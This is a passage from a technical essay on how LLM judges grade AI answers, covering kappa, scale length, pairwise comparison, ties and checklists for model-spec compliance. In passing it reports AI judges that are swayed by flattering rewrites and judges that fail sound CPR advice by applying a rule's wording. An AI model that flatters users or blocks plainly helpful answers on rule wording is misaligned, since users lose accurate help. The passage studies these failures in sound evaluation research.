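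Much of this gap comes from the measure, macro F1. Suppose a judge ignored the reports and chose verdicts at random, giving each one as often as the experts did. Its precision, recall and F1 for each verdict would all equal that verdict's share of all verdicts. The shares add up to 1, so macro F1 would average 1/2 with two possible verdicts and 1/3 with three, however common each verdict was.

With two grades, the real judges averaged a macro F1 of 0.73, which is 46% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. With three, they averaged 0.545, or 32% of the way. If they had stayed at 32% after "partially" and "not satisfied" were merged, macro F1 would still have risen to 0.66. The lower chance level with three grades therefore accounts for about three fifths of the gap. The rest is a real difference in how well the verdicts matched, though some improvement is unsurprising because confusing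 the two merged grades no longer counts as an error.

No judge in this comparison received a two-grade prompt, so the result doesn't show how a judge would have graded if it had to choose between met and not met. It might have passed some of the partly satisfied criteria. Google's system ranked first, OpenAI's second and Perplexity's third both before and after the merger.

The wording of the criteria had a clearer effect. When Sharma and colleagues had a language model add detail to each criterion, macro F1 on two grades fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. The number of grades stayed the same, so a change in the chance level can't explain the drop.

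Pulipaka and colleagues also merged grades, treating 3 or more out of 5 as a failure. When a person and the judge graded 50 answers for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), merging the grades raised exact agreement from 54% to 78%. But kappa fell from 0.73 (quadratically weighted) on five grades to 0.54 on two. The earlier example of merging four grades into two showed the same reversal.

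*JudgeSense* (2026) measures how much judges' answers depend on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt was reworded, nineteen judges lost about three times as much consistency rating coherence on a five-point scale as they did judging factuality on a two-point scale. After the researchers merged grades 1 to 3 into one group and 4 and 5 into another, the loss for coherence shrank by 59%, to about a third more than the loss for factuality, so most of the apparent difference between the tasks had come from the number of grades.

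### What a judge does with 101 grades

*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) tested rating scales for choosing which answers to train a model on. Three judges scored 15,406 candidate answers in several formats, including pass/fail, 1–5 and 0–100. Because the judges used some scores much more than others, the 0–100 scale was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used grades, though this was still two to three times as many as the 1–5 scale provided.

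With pass/fail scoring, several candidates tied for the top score in 77–78% of prompts, so most selections were made by chance. Some statistics don't reveal this problem. Pass/fail ranked first among the formats on Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that adjusts for ties, but last on tau-a, which doesn't, and on a direct check of how often the top choices agreed.

The researchers then trained 66 models on the selected answers. The selected data worked better than randomly chosen data. Finer grades had helped the judges separate individual answers, but the researchers could not detect any difference between the formats after training.

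### Whether models and people respond differently

Of these experiments, only Li and colleagues' had both people and models rate the same items on different scales, and it gives little sign that the two respond differently. Over all items, changing the range shifted a single model's reliability by about 0.02 and a single person's by about 0.08. Most of the change among people came from the six men on the 0–10 scale. Since every scale allowed fractions, the experiment can't show whether people and models respond differently to the number of grades.

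Separate studies of people and models suggest that the two respond to scale length in similar ways. People agree exactly with each other less often on longer scales, and so do models. Both usually gain more from the first few extra grades than from later ones, and both leave much of a 0–100 scale unused. The crowd workers who judged political statements gave many scores that were multiples of 10, and Gondara and colleagues' judges used the equivalent of about ten grades.

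People and models may also respond differently to a change of scale. People can tire of a long scale or find it slow, as Preston and Colman's respondents did, while a model doesn't tire. Models may be more sensitive to odd ranges such as −3 to 3, although these studies didn't test people on the same ranges. The choice of model also matters. Li and colleagues ran their models without extended reasoning, so newer reasoning models might respond differently. On summaries and chatbot answers, Mistral 7B was the least consistent of the six models across ranges, though it did as well as the larger models on the other tasks.

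Li and colleagues' experiment could be repeated using only whole numbers, on scales with 2, 5, 7 and 101 grades, to test the effect of the number of grades directly. Each person and model would also need to grade everything twice on at least one scale. Otherwise, ordinary variation between sessions could again look like an effect of the scale.

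## Pairwise comparison as an alternative to a scale

A grader who can't decide between a 4 and a 5 may still be sure that one tobacco plan is better than another. In pairwise comparison, the grader makes only that choice. This removes the effect of differences in strictness, because a strict grader would mark both plans down. The two graders in the first section never gave the same grade because one always graded one grade lower, but they would agree about which of any two answers was better.

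A pairwise choice doesn't record how much better the winner is. A plan with no moral remarks gets one win whether it beats a plan with one such remark or a plan that opens with a page of ethical questions.

When two answers are nearly equal, the choice is close to a coin toss. Take the noisier graders from the rounding example, whose impressions on a 0–100 scale have a noise standard deviation of 12:

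| True gap between answers | Better answer wins | Two graders agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 55% | 50% |
| 10 points | 72% | 60% |
| 20 points | 88% | 79% |
| 30 points | 96% | 93% |

Agreement on pairwise comparisons depends heavily on which pairs the graders see. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two answers came from similarly good models, and nearly 100% of the time when one model was much better.

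For randomly chosen pairs without ties, two graders agree as often as they would on pass/fail grades with the pass mark at the median. If their impressions correlate at 0.8, so do the differences they see between answers, and the arcsine formula again gives 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59. Unlike with pass/fail grades, these figures don't fall when one grader is stricter than the other. Seeing both answers together might also make the graders' impressions more precise, but this calculation doesn't assume that.

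### Turning choices into scores

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns many choices into a score for each item. It gives every item a strength v and assumes that

P(A beats B) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B))

An item's score is usually the logarithm of its strength, so the first item's score minus the second's is the logarithm of the odds that the first beats the second.

Suppose the plan with no moral remark beats the plan with one sentence in 60% of comparisons, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The plan with one sentence beats the plan with a page of questions in 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the worst plan is given a score of 0, the middle plan scores ln(4) = 1.39 and the best plan scores 1.39 + ln(1.5) = 1.79. The model predicts that the best plan beats the worst with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. If the observed rate is different, software finds the scores that make all the results most likely.

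The model estimates the size of a difference only from how often graders disagree about it. If every grader preferred the plan with no moral remark to the plan with a one-sentence remark, the estimated gap would be infinite, however trivial the remark. A language-model judge that makes the same choice on every run has this problem, so a developer has to pool results over many answers or judges. The scores are also relative. Adding 10 to all three leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so the scores can't show whether any plan complies with the rule.

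### Comparative judgement in schools

In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed building scales from comparisons. Alastair Pollitt brought the method into exam research, where it is called comparative judgement. In *Finding a proper role for human judgement in the examination system*, Pollitt and Elliott (2003) describe examiners who had judged scripts against an internal standard and then switched to comparing them directly with each other.

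The reported reliabilities can be very high. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays and obtained a reliability of 0.97. The usual statistic in this field is scale separation reliability:

reliability = (V − E) / V

V is the variance of the estimated scores, and E, the average of their squared standard errors, is the part due to error.

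Whitehouse and Pollitt used adaptive pairing, in which software uses earlier results to match essays of similar quality. This spares judges the obvious pairs, but it can inflate the reliability estimate. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports simulations in which random data produced reliability values above 0.8. An essay that wins its first comparisons by luck is next paired with other early winners, and beating them raises its score more than beating early losers would. It is rarely paired with early losers again, so few comparisons can correct the gap between the two groups. The scores spread out, and the reliability formula counts that spread as real differences in quality.

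An experiment measured how much adaptive pairing inflates reliability, using 150 essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at 16. (*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* later used the same essays.) One set of examiners judged adaptive pairs and another judged random pairs. The adaptive pairs gave a reliability of 0.97, which fell to 0.84 after the researchers corrected it using a subset of essays that had all been compared with each other. The random pairs gave 0.72. Yet the scores from random pairs correlated slightly better with outside measures, so the higher reliability didn't mean better scores. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), such concerns led one company to make its pairing less adaptive and another, the largest in the field, to stop developing its own adaptive method.

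High reliability also requires many comparisons. Researchers who pooled 49 assessments in 2019 found that a reliability of 0.70 needed 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 needed 26 to 37. Each comparison covers two pieces, so 100 pieces would need roughly 500 to 700 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 for 0.90. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough. They also recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, up from the customary 0.7. If the 2019 figures are right, ten comparisons per piece would fall short of that, giving only about 0.7.

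### Best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, the rater sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. Four items form six pairs, and the two answers settle five of them, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared this method with a nine-point scale. Online workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were. Each term received 20 ratings on the scale, and the researchers collected the same total number of best-worst judgements. They then split the judgements randomly into halves, calculated scores from each half and correlated the two sets:

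| Terms | Best-worst | Nine-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,207 terms | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Phrases with a negation | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong" | 0.79 | 0.17 |

Best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many judgements to reach the rating scale's 0.95, but each judgement required reading four terms instead of one. Workers therefore read twelve terms to make three best-worst judgements, compared with ten terms for ten ratings, so the advantage disappears if effort is measured by reading time. This matters little for single words but a lot for long AI answers.

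The advantage on difficult phrases is more robust. With a quarter as many best-worst judgements, so that both methods require the same amount of reading, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a reliability of about 0.48 for the positive phrases with a negation, still far above the rating scale's 0.17. All 83 of these phrases are positive, so they probably differ little from one another. Workers can see that one is slightly more positive than another even when they can't place either consistently on a scale.

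### Why these figures are higher than kappa

A reliability of 0.97 for essays describes scores pooled from many judgements, while a kappa of 0.5 on a five-point scale describes single grades from two raters, so the two figures don't show that comparisons work better. Pooling would make the five-point grades much more reliable too. In the earlier model of normally distributed impressions, two graders on a seven-point scale had a plain kappa of 0.31 and a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.75. If 0.75 is taken as the reliability of one grader, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.97 for the average of ten.

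Kiritchenko and Mohammad's data show the same contrast between single and pooled ratings. When they gave workers a term a second time, 37% of the ratings changed, by an average of 1.27 points, yet the average of ten ratings had a reliability of 0.95. A fair test would give both methods the same items and the same reading time, and compare their pooled scores.

### Models distracted by style

One reason to ask people for comparisons instead of ratings is that they find it hard to keep a steady standard from one item to the next. But a language-model judge shown two answers side by side may give too much weight to superficial differences between them. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with four openly available Llama and Qwen models.

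In one experiment, researchers first recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each AI judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering, with instructions to leave its facts and errors unchanged. When the judges compared the two answers directly, they switched to the rewritten one in about 35% of cases. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, their scores switched to favoring the rewritten answer in only 9%.

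Part of this gap might exist because scores are less sensitive to any difference between answers. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would never switch its preference, and some rewritten answers might have been so close to the winner that any rewording could matter. A second experiment makes this explanation less convincing. Tripathi and colleagues wrote answers that followed three formatting rules and others that broke one, two or all three, so they knew which answer was better. When they made the rule-breaking answers more assertive, the two larger judges became much worse at picking the better answer in comparisons, especially when the other answer broke only one or two rules. The scores these judges gave to individual answers stayed about as accurate as before.

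These results favour separate scores for checking explicit rules, but they don't show which method is better for judging general quality. In the 2023 MT-Bench experiment, with ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people's choices 66% of the time when it compared answers directly and 60% when it scored them separately. With ties excluded, agreement was 85% for both methods.

### Order effects and cycles

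A comparison also introduces an error that grading a single answer can't, because the order of the two answers can affect the judge's choice. The Bradley-Terry model can include this effect by multiplying the first answer's strength by a constant. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally strong answers 70% of the time, which makes the constant 7/3. The plan with no moral remark would beat the page of questions 93% of the time when it came first and 72% when it came second. It would beat the plan with one stray sentence 78% of the time when it came first but only 39% when it came second. The order would therefore change the likely winner only in the second, closer pair.

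*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how often 17 judges changed their verdict when the answers swapped places. On MT-Bench, the share of verdicts that changed ranged from 3.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 19% for Qwen 3 8B. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, it ranged from 2% to 38%. Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench when the order stayed the same, with an alpha of 0.992 between runs, so rerunning an identical prompt would not have revealed its sensitivity to order.

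Order effects were much larger when the answers differed less. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eight judges to compare chatbot answers that differed mainly in where an advertisement appeared. Even the most stable judges reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the answers were swapped. The eight included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which changed fewer than 4% of their verdicts on MT-Bench. A judge that rarely reverses its decisions on one benchmark may therefore still be unreliable on close pairs.

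Comparisons can also form cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C. Scores can't, because numbers always have an order. In an appendix, Tripathi and colleagues report such inconsistencies in 10.8% of samples for Llama 3 8B and 7.6% for Llama 3 70B, two older models. A judge can produce cycles without being confused. If three answers are equally good and the judge picks at random, a quarter of such triples will form a cycle. The judge may also weigh different qualities in each pair, such as completeness in one and tone in another. Equal Bradley-Terry scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning, which fits a judge that picks at random. But the model would also give equal scores to answers that a judge puts in the same cycle every time, and so would miss the judge's clear preference in each pair.

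When a model sees more than two answers at once, its ranking of any two can also depend on the others. When the same Llama models ranked three answers, replacing one reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of samples. A developer using best-worst scaling with a model would need to check for this.

### A tie is a middle grade

A pairwise comparison gives judges two options, or three if ties are allowed. Like the extra points on a longer scale, the tie option helps only if judges use it correctly, in this case for pairs of about equal quality. Without it, judges who have no preference must choose arbitrarily, but using it too often hides real differences.

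Without special instructions, models seldom choose a tie. On pairs of answers that Tripathi and colleagues had matched in quality, the judges declared ties in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, but when they scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn pairs a tie. It chose the opposite winner from people in 1,102 cases, compared with 817 for a method that checked answers for short pieces of information, but it also picked the same winner as people more often than that method did.

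Instructions meant to correct a judge's bias can overcorrect it. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, September 2026) studied judges that favoured answers with citations. On one set of pairs with the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time. The researchers tested five prompts, ranging from a plain request for a preference to a strict rule that required ties, on three kinds of pair.

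A tie is correct for answers with the same content, and strict prompts produced more ties on these pairs. A tie is also reasonable for answers that differed only slightly in detail, since at least one of two human annotators chose it for 96% of the pairs. When both answers reached the right conclusion but one left out a necessary step in the reasoning, people called only 9% of the pairs ties, so a tie usually meant that the judge had missed a real difference.

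On this third kind, a prompt that put correctness first lowered the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the better answer to 71.5%, and DeepSeek V4-Flash's rate to 79%. With the strictest prompt, these rates fell to 11% and 15%, and GPT-5.5's was 2%. Almost all the other verdicts were ties, so the judges used only one of their three available grades for most of these pairs. They still spotted plainly wrong answers at least 93% of the time, so a test with only obvious errors would not have revealed the drop.

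The judges also mostly called ties on pairs that people could separate. When the judges were given the correctness-first prompt, people had called a tie on only 12% of the pairs that Claude tied and 15% of those that DeepSeek tied, hardly more than the 9% expected if the judges had picked pairs at random.

Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost distinctions with a two-step method. One call summarised each answer's content and reasoning in a standard form without citations, and a second call compared the summaries. The three commercial judges then chose the better answer in 97% to 100% of cases, at more than five times the cost. However, the first step explicitly recorded missing support, so some of the judging took place before the comparison.

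The version of Bradley-Terry that Ai and colleagues used has a separate term, ν, for the tendency to declare ties. Leaving out the order effect:

P(tie) = ν√(v(A) × v(B)) / (v(A) + v(B) + ν√(v(A) × v(B)))

For two equal answers, the probability of a tie simplifies to ν / (2 + ν), which is about 5% when ν is 0.1 and 50% when ν is 2. The wording of the prompt can change ν without changing the judge's assessment of either answer's quality, much as moving the boundaries of a middle grade changes how often graders use it.

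### An 85% match and a kappa of 0.51

Ties probably also explain why exact agreement was so much higher than kappa in a study of 21 judges that Norman and colleagues published in June 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa on MT-Bench, but it was only 0.511, even though the model matched people's choices 84.9% of the time. The other judges had similar gaps, which the researchers take as evidence that exact agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate.

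The chance agreement needed to turn one figure into the other follows from rearranging the formula for kappa:

e = (p − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) = 0.69

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to MT-Bench's balanced labels, with people choosing A, B or a tie about equally often. But balanced labels make chance agreement low. The table shows the kappa that 84.9% agreement would give under different assumptions:

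| Assumption | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three labels, used equally | 33% | 0.77 |
| Two labels, used equally | 50% | 0.70 |
| Chance agreement implied by the reported figures | 69% | 0.51 |

With two labels, chance agreement would reach 69% only if the judge and the people both chose the same position, such as the first answer, about 81% of the time. Their choices would then be far from evenly split between the two positions.

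More likely, the two figures cover different pairs. Norman and colleagues say that their exact agreement leaves out pairs that people called ties. Kappa seems to include them, since the labels for MT-Bench are A, B and tie. Suppose people call a fifth of all pairs ties, the judge never does, and the judge matches people on 83% of the rest, the typical rate for the 21 judges. Over all pairs, agreement is then 66% and chance agreement is 40%, so kappa is 0.44, almost exactly the typical kappa in the study. The same calculation gives Gemini's 0.51 if people called about 15% of pairs ties.

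Such tie rates are plausible. In one comparison between human judges in the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, both judges chose a winner in 479 of 721 cases. At least one judge called a tie in the remaining third, so ties made up at least a sixth of all votes.

Results from RewardBench, another of the study's benchmarks, also suggest that balanced labels do not cause large gaps between percentage agreement and kappa. RewardBench has no ties, and the researchers randomised which answer came first, so the two labels were balanced. Gemini's agreement was 95.6% and its kappa was 0.898, close to the 0.91 that chance agreement of 50% would predict.

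The kappa of 0.51 is also less disappointing when compared with human agreement. With ties included, two people agreed on 63% of the 2023 cases, which gives a kappa of about 0.45 using that paper's chance level of 33%. The two kappas may come from different sets of pairs, so this doesn't show that Gemini agrees with people better than they agree with each other. But it suggests that much of the remaining disagreement comes from pairs on which people disagree too.

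## Pass/fail, checklists and grades for compliance with a written specification

A pairwise comparison can show that one tobacco plan is better than another, but it can't show how often a model breaks a rule in its specification. To measure that, a grader has to judge each answer against the rule. The grader can pass or fail the answer, give it a grade, or answer several yes/no questions whose results the developer adds up.

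### Reasons to choose pass/fail or grades

The simplest argument for pass/fail is that many compliance decisions are yes/no. An answer either goes into a training set or stays out, and a compliance rate is the share of answers that pass. A developer can also define pass and fail in one sentence each, which is much harder to do for seven grades.

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) used yes/no questions to assess how chatbots respond to people with psychosis. Two of the questions were whether the response validates the user's delusion and whether it fails to suggest professional help. Two people answered seven questions about 64 responses and reached a kappa of 0.80. The researchers chose this format partly because an earlier team had found very little agreement between AI judges and people on a 10-point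 scale. But the earlier criteria were broader and didn't focus on one condition, so the improvement may have had little to do with the number of grades.

A clear definition can also produce clear but wrong verdicts. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models against specifications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three of its judges marked as failing answers that explained CPR to someone whose friend had nearly drowned, because OpenAI's rule asked for a disclaimer and only generic advice. The judges applied the rule's wording but missed its purpose, and a scale with more points wouldn't have prevented that.

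Grades can distinguish partial compliance from complete failure. A pass/fail grader who fails the tobacco plan with one stray sentence gives it the same label as a refusal to write any plan. A pass can also hide differences between answers. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, describe a user who wanted to build self-defence tools. All the OpenAI models they tested refused to explain how to make a gun, and the compliance check passed every answer, although only some suggested safer alternatives. A grade could have separated these answers, but so could a second yes/no question about whether the answer offered an alternative.

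Grades can also record severity, provided that graders don't use them to express doubt. *HarmBench*, a set of harmful requests and model responses, shows how the two can be confused. Three people voted on whether each response carried out the request. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) added up the votes to score each response from 0 to 3, and interpreted the middle scores as partial successes for the attacker. But a score of 1 could also come from a harmless response that one person misread.

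Grades can show changes between model versions that a pass rate misses. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5 Thinking complied on 89% of the 596 prompts and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 percentage points, so the drop could easily be chance. The seven-point scores behind these rates could show whether the failures had become milder, for example if most had moved from 2 to 5. An average score can also mislead, because it rises even when the only change is that answers that already passed move from 6 to 7.

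Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute rates too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often people make similar requests. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan warns that a difference between 95% and 98% adherence may not be meaningful.

Ahmed and colleagues asked judges for true or false in their audit but used a 1–5 scale in their search for good test prompts. With true or false, most answers would have counted as compliant, which would have given the search little information for comparing prompts.

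### Choosing a pass mark

A developer who collects grades can convert them to pass/fail later, but can't recover grades from pass/fail labels. OpenAI could move its pass mark from 6 to 7 without running the judge again, or send every answer with a median of 5 or 6 to a person.

Keeping the grades doesn't stop graders from disagreeing near the pass mark. Take the two kinds of grader from the rounding example, whose impressions on a 0–100 scale have a noise standard deviation of 12 or 4. If two equally strict graders use the same pass mark, the chance that they give an answer different verdicts depends on how far its true level is from that mark:

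| Distance from the pass mark | Noise SD 12 | Noise SD 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 5 points | 45% | 19% |
| 10 points | 32% | 1% |
| 20 points | 9% | almost 0% |

The precise graders' scores have a reliability of 0.96 in a mixed batch, but the graders still disagree on half of the answers that fall exactly on the pass/fail line. Greater precision only narrows the range of doubtful answers around that line. Graders could therefore disagree more about a model that often adds one mild remark to its answers than about a model that lectures everyone, because more of the first model's answers may fall near the line.

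Judges can disagree about grades and still agree on a yes/no verdict when few answers are borderline. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) had two models score 140 responses to harmful requests. The models gave the same harm score to 63% of the responses and the same refusal score to 41%, but they agreed on whether the response had complied with the request in 95% of cases (a kappa of 0.90).

Merging labels had a similar effect in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which studied what models do when a user disputes a claim. On responses that two people had labelled the same way, the judge matched their label 44.9% of the time when there were four labels. After the four were merged into two (the model kept its claim or dropped it), the judge matched their label 85.2% of the time. Random guessing would also match more often with two labels, but if all labels were equally common, its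 match rate would rise only from 25% to 50%.

A systematic difference in strictness is harder to dismiss. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) graded compliance with AI regulation, and the model that most often matched the median expert did so on 60% of excerpts. Some other models tended to give higher scores than the experts, which would let some failures pass.

When a judge votes several times on a response, a majority vote may not be the best pass mark. *CompOrca* (2026) labelled whether the responses in a large training set did what the user asked. Its judge gave a yes/no verdict five times, so the number of "no" votes works like a grade from 0 to 5. A majority vote would pass responses with one or two "no" votes, but people labelled 55% of those with one and 60% of those with two as non-compliant. Failing every response with any "no" votes would have matched people better on these responses, which were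 rare because the judge was unanimous on 96% of the training set.

The rule for combining several judges' verdicts also acts as a pass mark. Zhang and colleagues looked for scenarios in which all five OpenAI models broke the specification, since this might point to a fault in the specification. Among the scenarios where the models' answers differed most, all five models were counted as breaking it in 9.7% when two of three judges had to flag an answer, and in 49.4% when one judge was enough.

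### When violations are rare

Most answers from a well-trained model comply with most rules, which makes agreement between judges hard to interpret. Suppose two judges grade 100 answers:

| | B flags a violation | B passes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A flags a violation | 2 | 3 |
| A passes the answer | 3 | 92 |

The judges agree on 94 of the 100 answers. Each flags 5%, so they would agree on 90.5% by chance (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95). Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. If each had flagged half the answers, the same 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88.

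The low kappa reflects a real problem, because the judges agreed on only two of the eight answers that either of them flagged. This kappa is also very imprecise. It would fall to 0.19 if B had passed one of the two answers that both judges flagged, and rise to 0.52 if B had flagged one of the three that only A flagged.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative called AC1, which uses a different estimate of chance agreement. With two labels, it is

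e = 2q(1 − q)

where q is the average share of answers that the judges flag. Gwet's reasoning is that raters guess only on difficult items, so when nearly everything passes, little of the agreement comes from luck. In the example, e is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or 0.93.

Critics object that AC1 can be high even when judges haven't looked at the answers. Two judges who each flag a random 5% of answers would agree 90.5% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.90. Werner Vach and Oke Gerke argued in 2023 that AC1 is therefore no substitute for kappa, and that the usual verbal labels for kappa shouldn't be applied to AC1.

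Both measures depend on how common violations are. Suppose each judge catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant answers, and the judges' mistakes are independent:

| Share of answers that violate the rule | Exact agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 96% | 0.22 | 0.96 |

The judges are equally good in every row, but kappa falls and AC1 rises as violations become rarer. Reporting agreement on violations and on passes separately is more informative. In the 100-answer example, when one judge flags an answer, the other also flags it 40% of the time, and when one passes an answer, the other also passes it 97% of the time.

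A developer can also put extra violations in the test sample and then reweight the results to match how often violations really occur. *CompOrca* did this with its unanimous labels. People agreed with 97.3% of the "compliant" labels but only 86.7% of the "non-compliant" ones. Overall agreement was 92.0% in the sample and 97.2% after reweighting. The reweighted figure alone would have hidden the lower agreement on non-compliance.

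*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, May 2026) reports an extreme case of high percentage agreement with a low Krippendorff's alpha. Six LLM judges answered yes/no questions about a chatbot's responses to two kinds of request. The first asked for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and the second involved violence, crime or similar harms. On whether the chatbot had refused, the judges agreed 99.8% of the time for the first kind, but alpha was only 0.40. For the second kind, they agreed 95.5% of the time, but alpha was 0.90. The chatbot hardly ever refused the first kind of request, so a few disagreements were enough to bring alpha down.

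Rare violations don't explain every low kappa. Ahmed and colleagues had three people label 60 answers, and kappa between pairs was 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. They attribute the low agreement to the small number of non-compliant answers. But GPT-4.1, one of the three models that wrote the answers, scored 79% in their audit. If a fifth of answers broke the rules, the judges in the table above would have a kappa of 0.67. Unless the sample had far fewer violations than the audit, the three people must have read the rules differently or labelled carelessly.

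### Adding up pass/fail criteria

A checklist adds up several yes/no judgements to give a more detailed score. For the tobacco plan, a grader could check whether the answer gives a complete plan, starts with the plan, leaves out moral remarks and sets no conditions. The plan with one stray sentence meets three of these four criteria. Ten criteria would give 11 possible totals, and the grader would never have to choose between a 7 and an 8.

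For *HealthBench*, which OpenAI published in 2025 to test health advice, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for content that an answer should avoid. A language-model judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, count 57,237 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, or about 11 per conversation.

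Different answers can have the same total. Suppose a conversation has two useful criteria worth 6 points each and a harmful one worth −6. An answer that meets all three criteria scores 6 out of 12, as does a harmless answer that meets only one useful criterion. A developer who cares about the harm has to look at that criterion separately or let it override the others. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) gives an unsafe response 0% and a safe one at least 30%, while each rule about behaviour changes the score by about 7 points, so one mistaken verdict on safety can change the score more than four mistaken verdicts on behaviour.

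The Spearman-Brown formula, with criteria in place of raters, can estimate the reliability of a checklist's total if the criteria are roughly interchangeable measures of one quality and their errors are independent. Under those assumptions, if pairs of criteria correlate at 0.2, the total of ten criteria would have a reliability of 0.71.

Compliance criteria often measure different things. For example, whether an answer has the right format may be unrelated to whether it moralizes. If all ten criteria were unrelated, the formula would give a reliability of 0, even if two graders agreed perfectly on every criterion. In that case, it is better to have two graders apply the whole checklist and compare their totals.

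The formula can also give too high a figure when one judge applies every criterion. If the judge is lenient towards confident writing, a confident answer will pass more criteria than it should, and this shared error makes the criteria correlate. Suppose half of the 0.2 correlation comes from real quality and half from the judge's leniency. The formula still gives 0.71, but only 36% of the variation in total scores reflects real quality.

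Independent errors do cancel out in a long checklist. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) split expert answers to 120 questions about office documents into 5,414 claims. Three judges voted on whether a model's answer contained each claim. Any two judges reached the panel's verdict on only 78% to 89% of claims (a kappa of 0.58 to 0.77), even though both belonged to the panel. Yet when the panel graded the same answers again, a model's overall score varied by a standard deviation of less than 0.2 percentage points. Sampling new answers from the model changed the score more than regrading did. However, the small variation shows only that the same panel gives repeatable scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed stricter than the other two judges, so a panel with different members could give quite different totals.

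Chen and colleagues tried to improve checklists by removing criteria that judges apply inconsistently. For each criterion, they count the answers on which all judges agree and calculate

score = (1 + answers with full agreement) / (2 + all answers)

With a threshold of 0.80, a criterion is kept if the judges agree on nine of ten answers (10/12 = 0.83) and dropped if they agree on eight (9/12 = 0.75). On a legal benchmark with human labels, dropping criteria this way raised kappa between the judges' majority verdict and people from 0.604 to 0.743. Some of that gain would be expected from removing the hardest criteria. The judges were still too lenient, marking criteria as met 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for people. The method needs at least three judges, so it brought no extra gain on *HealthBench*, where the researchers used two.

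They also looked for the smallest set of criteria that would still rank AI systems correctly. The information from a pass/fail criterion is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance that a system meets it, so the most useful criteria are those that about half the systems meet. On one set of financial tasks, 49 well-chosen criteria reproduced the reference ranking as well as 131 random ones. A criterion that every system meets provides no information by this measure and can be left out of a ranking, but a developer should keep testing a safety rule even if no current model breaks it.

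More elaborate scoring didn't always agree better with human judgments. Chen and colleagues weighted some criteria more heavily and subtracted points for violations, depending on the type of task. On the financial benchmark, these scores and plain pass/fail totals both correlated at 0.88 with a human ranking of the systems.

Dev and colleagues compared checklists with a single overall grade more directly. They tested judges on school essays, two kinds of biology task and *HarmBench*, and measured how far each judge's grade was from the experts'. Asking about one item at a time and adding up the yes/no answers had no consistent advantage, although it may help smaller models or tasks with long lists of items. Splitting a general rubric into weighted subcriteria did consistently worse than a single grade. For the essays, the experts had given one overall grade, which probably favoured judges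 that did the same. The headline result is that a single rubric cut the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but this compares stronger models with weaker ones, all using a single rubric, so it doesn't measure the advantage over a checklist.

### Formats in published compliance tests

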